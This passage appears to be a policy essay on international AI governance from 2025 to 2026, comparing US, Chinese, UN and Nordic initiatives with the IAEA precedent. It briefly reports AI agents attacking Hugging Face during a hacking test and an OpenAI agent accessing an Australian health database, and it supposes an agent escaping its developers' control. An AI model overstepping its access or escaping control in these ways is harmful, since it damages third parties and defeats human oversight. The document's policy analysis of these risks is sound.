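That September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. Trump did not explain how AI would do the work. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized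 control and global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible because Trump was offering AI as a tool for checking laboratories, while Kratsios was refusing international control of AI itself.

Kratsios repeated the refusal at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The United States attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July, but it sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office to speak about adoption and economic growth.

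When Trump returned to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he now called AI "super intelligence" and said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But he promised to watch the technology closely. He took a similar tone in Shenzhen two months later, calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", VOA reported.

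### The administration's case

Kratsios argues that most countries' urgent problem is getting AI at all. In New Delhi he said that developing countries were falling behind at a "fundamental inflection point", and urged them to use AI in health care, education, farming and public services. He defines AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for one's own people, even if some of it is made abroad. On this view, a global regulator would slow down the countries that most need to catch up.

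Kratsios also argues for updating each sector's existing rules, because the same model may help a student with an essay or a doctor with a diagnosis, and the risks are very different. According to MeriTalk, he told the summit that this would give industry confidence that tomorrow's rules would be "common-sense developments of today's". A single AI authority would have to acquire the expertise of every regulator it replaced.

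This argument is reasonable for most everyday uses of AI, but weaker for harm that occurs before a model has reached any sector. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking abilities. Rules for hospitals or banks would not have covered the attack. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the Indian government's AI programme, cited it as a reason for proper regulation, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026).

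The administration has also refused commitments far weaker than a regulator, such as the Paris statement. Kratsios explained this kind of caution in September 2026, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) adds in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The worry makes sense because lock-in has made the IAEA hard to leave, so a government that does not want a global AI regulator can stop one most easily before it exists.

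Washington is less isolated than the UN speeches might suggest. The European Union has delayed its AI law's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, and the Atlantic Council describes European and other Western governments as more interested in growth than in new regulation.

### The network of institutes after its sponsor lost interest

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the closest test so far of what happens to an AI body when its sponsor's policy changes. The United States had launched and chaired the network, so the other members had reason to expect trouble when Trump's officials dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US institute.

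The network met in San Diego in early December 2025 and changed its name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

| | November 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Members | Nine countries and the European Union | The same ten, including the United States |
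| Leadership | United States as chair | Britain as coordinator |
| Stated aim | Advance AI safety, explain the risks and suggest ways to reduce harm | Build shared ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI |
| Main product | A joint test of one model | Guidance for organisations that test models |

The evidence that Washington was behind the new name is only circumstantial. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain had itself renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. All ten members could accept the word "measurement" in the new name.

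The network's first product under the new name, published in February 2026, was a list of points its members agreed on. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. Evaluators should also test models in several languages, because safeguards may work differently in each.

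The members left harder questions open. One was whether a test should begin with a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Another was how much to publish, since a full account of a dangerous ability may help someone reproduce it. Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold data on weapons and cyber attacks and methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

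In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test does not underestimate it. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

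The United States still has considerable influence on this work. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds primarily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI issued as a draft earlier in the year. The United States has not disowned the network either. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding it in November 2024, although CAISI did not take that name until seven months later.

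The network has kept all its members and produced more detailed work than it did under American leadership. By Gray's measure of meetings and outputs, it counts as alive. But its durability was only mildly tested, because the United States stepped back without leaving and the network had no budget of its own to lose. The American pledge of 2024 came from USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

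The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lost part of its original purpose. In 2024 its members agreed to suggest solutions to the risks they found. They now mostly publish guidance on how to test well, and leave others to decide what to do about a worrying result. This change may have been needed to keep Washington in the network, or it may reflect what technical institutes do best.

### What Washington sponsors instead

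The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration is not binding. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race also meant making American-led systems "the global default".

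The group has grown quickly. According to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026), India joined in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Kratsios rejected global governance in the same city that day. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration there on the opportunities of AI.

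The funding for Pax Silica is less clear. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), an article in a small outlet that examines official records, could not establish how much of that money the government had set aside or spent. Tanner and colleagues describe the fund as money repurposed from a 2022 law on semiconductors.

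The first large project would be a "Silicon Highway" for cargo, beginning in Panama. Shippers would submit manifests and customs declarations, and software would compare them with other records to identify suspicious shipments. Trusted cargo would clear customs faster, and customs officers would keep the legal power to decide. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the project, and applications closed in August. Bureaucracy Times had found no sign of an award by mid-November.

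Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), says the signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". It defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or transfer would give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and data networks that AI supply chains use. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed, on subjects from AI policy to the security of the technology.

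Among nuclear bodies, Pax Silica most resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the San Francisco text sets no common conditions for exports. Pax Silica also leaves out China, whereas the nuclear group included the Soviet Union. A country that dislikes Pax Silica's terms may therefore be able to buy Chinese technology instead.

The Netherlands, whose industry makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco. Neither was Germany or the EU. The meeting was a "Founders Retreat", so their absence may have more to do with who was invited than with any disagreement.

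Opposition has come from both outside and inside the group. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a member, protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

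The AI export programme offers other countries American chips, models and software as a package, and helps them pay for it. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank for developing countries, and several American lenders have their own schemes. The Commerce Department will include leading foreign AI companies in the packages so that buyers can develop their own AI industries. The Peace Corps plans to send up to 5,000 technical volunteers and advisers abroad over five years.

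Kratsios says the programme avoids locking customers in, but some customers are not convinced. The Atlantic Council reports a fear in Europe and elsewhere that Washington could shut down American systems to win a diplomatic dispute. The administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models has made that fear harder to dismiss. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI.

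At home, the government has relied on voluntary arrangements with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a licensing system. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what officials should test in that time, and that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with NIST only advising.

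On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported Trump's view that the firms would "self-police". He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An outside auditor could still learn a good deal, and a company that signed in public may be embarrassed to ignore the findings. If it ignores them anyway, the accord gives the government no power to stop a release.

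### Talking to China

The administration has been most willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main rival. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on this channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

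Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and it could be useful in much the same way. If an AI agent in one country escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other, the first government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the White House fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident and claim that it did not qualify as an incident.

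Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics are close to those covered by the network of institutes, to which China does not belong.

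Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The White House did not answer a request for comment before The Epoch Times published its report, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person's approval before a drone could choose a target, while the second would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to the drones.

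The Lima statement of 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding may cover far more, but only the participants know what China accepted. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show whether an officer or a computer approved a strike.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. That pressure is growing. China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an American Autonomous Warfare Command.

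Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the summit, and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This is a change from September, when he promised not to rein in AI. He has not said what the regulations would be.

Competition continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent thinks that competition need not affect the military understanding and that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington and Moscow also pursued arms control during an arms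 race, but they put their agreements in writing.

As of early December 2026, the two presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether officials have held a separate session of the dialogue.

Other governments have noticed the resemblance to the nuclear talks of the 1960s. In October, Shrivastava objected that safety rules should not come from the two leading countries alone, and asked for India to have a part in making them. Indian officials made a similar objection to the NPT. So far, the United States and China have not proposed rules for other countries. They are also less evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were when they wrote the NPT. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

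### Principle, rivalry, industry or control

The US administration's main objection seems to be to any international body having authority over American AI, not to global bodies in general. It supports the IAEA's inspections, is opening a fund at the World Bank and has kept its seat in the network of institutes. There is some evidence of broader hostility, since American officials use much the same language each time they reject global AI governance, and they rejected even the harmless Paris statement.

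Rivalry with China accounts for the chip controls and much of Pax Silica. It poorly explains why Washington rejected a text that most American allies had signed, because a country competing for partners would normally want to please them. The Biden administration was also competing with China, and it tried to write the common rules before Beijing could.

An export programme and an order that rules out licences clearly serve the companies' interests. Biden's negotiators protected the same companies from the Council of Europe's convention, so the motive to protect them does not depend on who is president. But the government does not always give way when its interests conflict with the companies'. The chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales, and the embargo hurt Anthropic. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the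 government uses their products.

Selective sponsorship fits more of the record than any of these explanations. The State Department convenes Pax Silica and chooses what to fund. The United States has the largest share of the votes at the World Bank. Developers give their models to American agencies, and no third country can outvote Washington in its talks with China. Heinkelmann-Wild found a similar preference in earlier American withdrawals, which were more common from bodies where a majority of members could decide. The network of institutes is a partial exception because Britain coordinates it, but it makes no decisions that could bind the United States.

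This explanation is easy to apply too loosely, since a critic can find some American control in almost anything the United States supports. The explanation would be wrong if Washington joined a body that could inspect American AI laboratories or overrule American officials. Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the biological weapons ban might test it, because other governments are unlikely to trust a system that only the United States can examine.

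## 2025 to 2026: AI bodies sponsored by others

Other governments have continued to build international AI bodies without the United States. The UN has a scientific panel and a new forum for governments, China has founded an organisation in Shanghai, and in September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for an institution that could check frontier models. Most of the companies that make those models are American, so the sponsors have to work out how much they can do without the US government.

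### The UN's panel and dialogue

The two UN bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In August 2025 the Assembly settled their terms without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produces a yearly report reviewing existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss the subject. Neither can make rules, and neither deals with military AI. The Assembly told the UN secretariat to support both from existing resources, although the UN was already short of cash.

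The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people from about 140 countries applied. Secretary-General António Guterres nominated the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American academics.

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Their first report came out in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it argues that governments need scientific evidence to make AI policy, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software work doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. It also documents links between flattering chatbots and severe mental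 health harms. The co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN members invited alongside companies, academics and campaign groups. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to put help building their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The IAEA's founders faced a similar demand from developing countries and made inspection a condition of the help they offered. The Dialogue cannot make the same exchange because it has no help to offer.

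Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised that month saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. They also noticed that the panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, there will be no meeting for the panel's last report to inform.

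The United States sent only working-level officials to the Dialogue in Geneva, but Kratsios gave the American statement on 23 September, when France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The United States has a veto in the Council but not in the Dialogue, which may explain why it sent someone more senior to the briefing. But the briefing was for ministers and took place in the UN's busiest week, so a more senior American would probably have attended anyway.

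### An organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) dates the proposal to 26 July, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join.

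On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a global AI cooperation body in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. The signatories also included Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and 10 were African and 12 Asian, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Speakers at the July discussion complained that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones. The second complaint seems unfair, since more than a third of the signatories were African. Three more African countries, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, joined two weeks later, as did Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign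 Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation is to widen access to civilian AI, expand cooperation on it and deal jointly with its risks. Its functions include training, joint research, matching supply with demand among members, and "aligning" national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He does not list inspection among them. He thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding rules. For now it is closer to a coordinating and development body than to a regulator.

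A council of all the members makes decisions, supported by a secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29, but the quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 14 if everyone present votes. With all 38 signatories as members, it would take 18. The rules he describes give China no veto or extra votes.

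Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and another for the poorest countries. The council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, and the organisation can earn revenue from joint projects. These rules give it more ways to raise money than most regulators have, and make it easier for a company to become a large donor.

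The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that the organisation could open with three members, two of which would form a quorum, and stay very small. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China became the first country to ratify. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two.

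| | IAEA in 1957 | WAICO in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications at the start | 26 | Three are enough |
| Position of the leading states | Lasting seats on the Board | The same vote as other members |
| What it promotes | Peaceful nuclear technology | Civilian AI |
| What it checks | That its help has no military use | Nothing yet |
| Notice a member must give to leave | None | At least a year |

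### China's motives

In the 1950s the United States wanted the IAEA to bring it prestige, influence over other countries' nuclear programmes and some trade, and it had at first hoped to slow an arms race. China's motives seem similar, but the evidence for them comes mostly from public statements, whereas historians of the IAEA can read secret American memos.

Prestige is an easy motive to see. Eisenhower announced his agency at the UN, and Xi Jinping hosted UN Secretary-General António Guterres at a conference in Shanghai. Xi opened the conference the day after the signing and called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres described it as a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, includes both remarks. Some participants in the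 July discussion thought the launch was mostly about appearances.

China's commercial motive is better documented than the American one was in 1953, because the agreement provides for matching suppliers with buyers. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and its companies would be the obvious suppliers. Common technical standards would also help them, since a country whose systems are built to Chinese standards will find it easier to keep buying Chinese products.

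China has less formal control over its organisation than the United States had over the IAEA. But it hosts the headquarters, keeps the treaty as its depositary, and will presumably be among the largest contributors. Stone's work on the IMF suggests looking for Chinese influence in these informal advantages, especially in whom the secretariat hires. Magliveras reports a suggestion that China will use the organisation to influence discussions at the UN.

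Little evidence so far suggests that China founded the organisation mainly to reduce danger. The agreement mentions risk, but it does not require Chinese developers to show their models to anyone, and it does not cover China's army. American officials also kept their own weapons out of IAEA inspections, but they did want inspectors to see what other countries did with American reactors.

The United States then undermined the IAEA by supplying its friends directly. China may be doing something similar without intending to. Participants in the July discussion pointed out that Chinese help to other countries has come more through open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomatic commitments. A government can use these models without joining an organisation in Shanghai. Participants also saw commercial pressure making Chinese companies more selective about what they release. If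 China kept its best models for members, the organisation would have something valuable to offer and could attach conditions to it, though it is unclear whether Beijing would want to attach safety conditions.

### The call for a UN institution

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the UN in New York. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews'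 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

News reports differ on how many governments signed the call. The text published on launch day lists 22 leaders. Two are from Finland and one, Ursula von der Leyen, is president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), counted 21 countries and the Commission. The call was open to new signatures, so another country may have joined overnight.

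The 20 include Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Britain's absence matters because its institute tests frontier models and coordinates the international network. Some governments have not committed to a single initiative. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both this call and the Shanghai agreement, and Kazakhstan also joined Washington's Pax Silica.

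The call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or bind anyone to a testing system. The thresholds would be especially hard to agree on, because someone has to decide which abilities count, get access to the model and test it for them. The signatories also did not say what a country or company would gain by submitting to verification. The IAEA offered reactors and fuel, and members of the NPT gained some assurance about their neighbours. An American developer would gain much less from an institution that its rivals in China had not joined.

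Critics also questioned whether a new institution was the right remedy. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that governments had lost control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European law and existing laws against hacking. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* also reports him saying that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible conduct. He is right that a global agreement would be slow, but his remedy depends on the EU and the United States using their laws, and one of them does not want to.

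Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch, a day before Trump's speech against global control of AI. Karadeglija reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that Prime Minister Mark Carney had recently discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. But when reporters asked whether Canada was taking the lead, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic laws and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI. Urke reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) that Norway's government was preparing an AI safety strategy in October. These steps may be useful, but neither is a negotiation over the proposed institution.

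### What developers need from the sponsors

Money is probably the easiest thing for the signatories to supply. Canada's investment in Bengio's work alone is many times what donors pledged when the network of AI safety institutes first met. The signatories also have expertise, since Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU all belong to that network.

Access to unreleased models is much harder to get, and the UN panel can only ask for it. When the panel published a brief on the loss of human control that September, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Participants in the July discussion said outsiders could see little of how the laboratories manage risk beyond what the companies choose to publish. China could order its developers to open their models to the Shanghai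 organisation, and no other sponsor outside the United States can compel access on that scale. But China has not offered to do this, and such an order would not cover American companies.

The governments behind the September call control some things that developers need. The Netherlands has its chip-printing machines, and the EU is a large market with its own AI law. In principle, these governments could bar models from their markets unless independent evaluators had tested them. A company might accept testing to keep its European customers, but it would have little reason to accept it for a small country acting alone.

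But many governments need American models more than the developers need any one government. After the embargo on Anthropic's models, many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American systems. A government worried about losing access will hesitate to shut those systems out. Washington could also retaliate, as it threatened to do in 2025 against countries that supported emissions rules for shipping.

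AI companies are willing to join international bodies that require little of them. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission with about 44 members, including the presidents of several countries and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Helping them is worthwhile, but it does not require companies to let anyone inspect their models.

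### Building without Washington

The best reason to start now is that institutions take a long time to build and American policy can change. The United States was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement and UNESCO because other members had kept them going. If a serious accident changed minds in Washington, an existing body with trained staff and agreed methods could expand much faster than diplomats could create a new one. Demand is also wide. Speakers from 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the call because the risks "cross borders", as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

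The test ban organisation is the most encouraging precedent, because its members built a working network even though the Senate had rejected the treaty. But it can detect explosions from a distance, whereas a tester normally needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Any institute can test a model once a company releases it, but by then it is too late for the call's main safeguard, testing before release. Washington is therefore the kind of sponsor that Heinkelmann-Wild considers hardest to replace, because it is part of the problem the body would address.

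Most participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. They agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's prospects. Several also feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would divide AI governance into two camps.

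Signatories of the September call could begin incident reporting with less American help than any other part of it would need. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia did not need Washington's consent to disclose this, and the other signatories could publish breaches of their own systems in a shared register. The register would be incomplete, because a government may learn of a breach only if the company tells it.

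## 2021 to 2026: the debate on an IAEA for AI

Many people had compared an AI institution to the IAEA before Støre did. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021, and Guterres backed the idea in 2023. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the nuclear analogy well worn. More supporters came forward in 2026, including a candidate to succeed Guterres, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would set standards for containing models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

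Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have controlled global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. In the nuclear case, though, they did so when it suited a powerful sponsor.

### Five conditions for a sponsor

The nuclear record suggests an argument that AI could get its own IAEA. It has five premises:

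1. A leading state expects to lose its lead, so it wants rules in place first.
2. It controls something that other states want and can offer it in exchange for inspection.
3. Its main rival also wants to restrain third parties.
4. Inspectors can check compliance without learning too many secrets.
5. A domestic coalition will pay for the agency.

| Premise | IAEA, 1957 | NPT, 1968 | AI, late 2026 |
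|---|---|---|---|
| Leader expects to lose its lead | Partly. The monopoly had gone, but the American arsenal was far larger. | Yes. The Soviet Union was catching up, and five states had the bomb. | Doubtful. American officials expect to stay ahead. |
| Leader controls something others want | Yes, reactors and fuel, though Moscow offered them too. | Yes, reactors and fuel, and protection for allies. | Yes, chips and leading models, though China offers open models. |
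| Rival wants to restrain others | No. Moscow did not inspect its own customers. | Yes. | Unclear. Neither government has proposed rules for other countries. |
| Checking costs few secrets | Yes. Inspectors stayed out of the sponsors' weapons plants. | Yes, for the same reason, though inspectors could miss hidden plants. | Partly for chips. Much harder for unreleased models. |
| A domestic coalition will pay | Yes. | Yes. | Not yet. |

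The IAEA opened in 1957 although the Soviet Union had little interest in restraining anyone, so an agency can begin without all five conditions. But the IAEA did very little inspecting until the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963. An AI forum or standards office could probably also open in poor conditions, while an inspectorate would need better ones.

In 1946 American officials expected to lose their atomic monopoly, which gave them a reason to trade it. Today's officials talk about AI as a race they intend to win. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged the United States to use its lead to create a global body. His proposal revives the 1946 reasoning, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to stay ahead. In the trade model of Carvalho and colleagues, leaders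 also keep inconvenient rules largely because they may lose their position.

The United States has plenty to offer. According to the UN panel, it has five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, and all other countries share about 10% of the total. As with reactors, few firms can make advanced chips, and a seller can attach conditions. But a reactor needs fresh fuel, and America's partners accepted IAEA inspectors in the 1960s partly because they depended on American supplies. A chip will keep working if the buyer and seller fall out, although newer chips will outperform it.

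Access to a model over the internet is more like fuel, because the supplier can cut it off at once. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, writes that in 2026 an American export control took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and that two weeks later the Commerce Department let about 100 American institutions use it. Using this leverage also weakens it. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or afford. Moscow once provided a similar alternative by offering reactors on easier terms, but reactor customers had to return for fuel, while a customer who has downloaded an open model can keep using it without the supplier.

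China's interest in restraining third parties is hard to judge. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* finds that American and Chinese experts already share a very general understanding of AI's harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures. Both governments would presumably like to keep powerful hacking tools from terrorists. But restraining third parties would mean restricting what Chinese companies release, and those releases have won Beijing friends. If Beijing held back an open model because of how foreigners might use it, that would be good evidence of a shared interest.

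Secrecy is probably the greatest difficulty. The nuclear sponsors could promote inspection because it fell mainly on other countries. But many of the AI models that most need inspection belong to companies in the likely sponsor's own country, the United States. Exempting those models would leave an agency with much less to inspect, while including them would require more of the United States than the IAEA or the NPT ever did. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a similar trade-off in 1946, when the Soviet Union would have seen any monitoring open enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat.

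The US Senate approved the IAEA Statute and the NPT. No comparable majority has formed for an AI agency, though pressure is growing. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that American officials privately call a completely hands-off approach untenable, because fears about hacking forced them to improvise regulation twice that summer. Improvising controls on American companies is still a much smaller commitment than funding an international agency.

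### What the IAEA's tools could check

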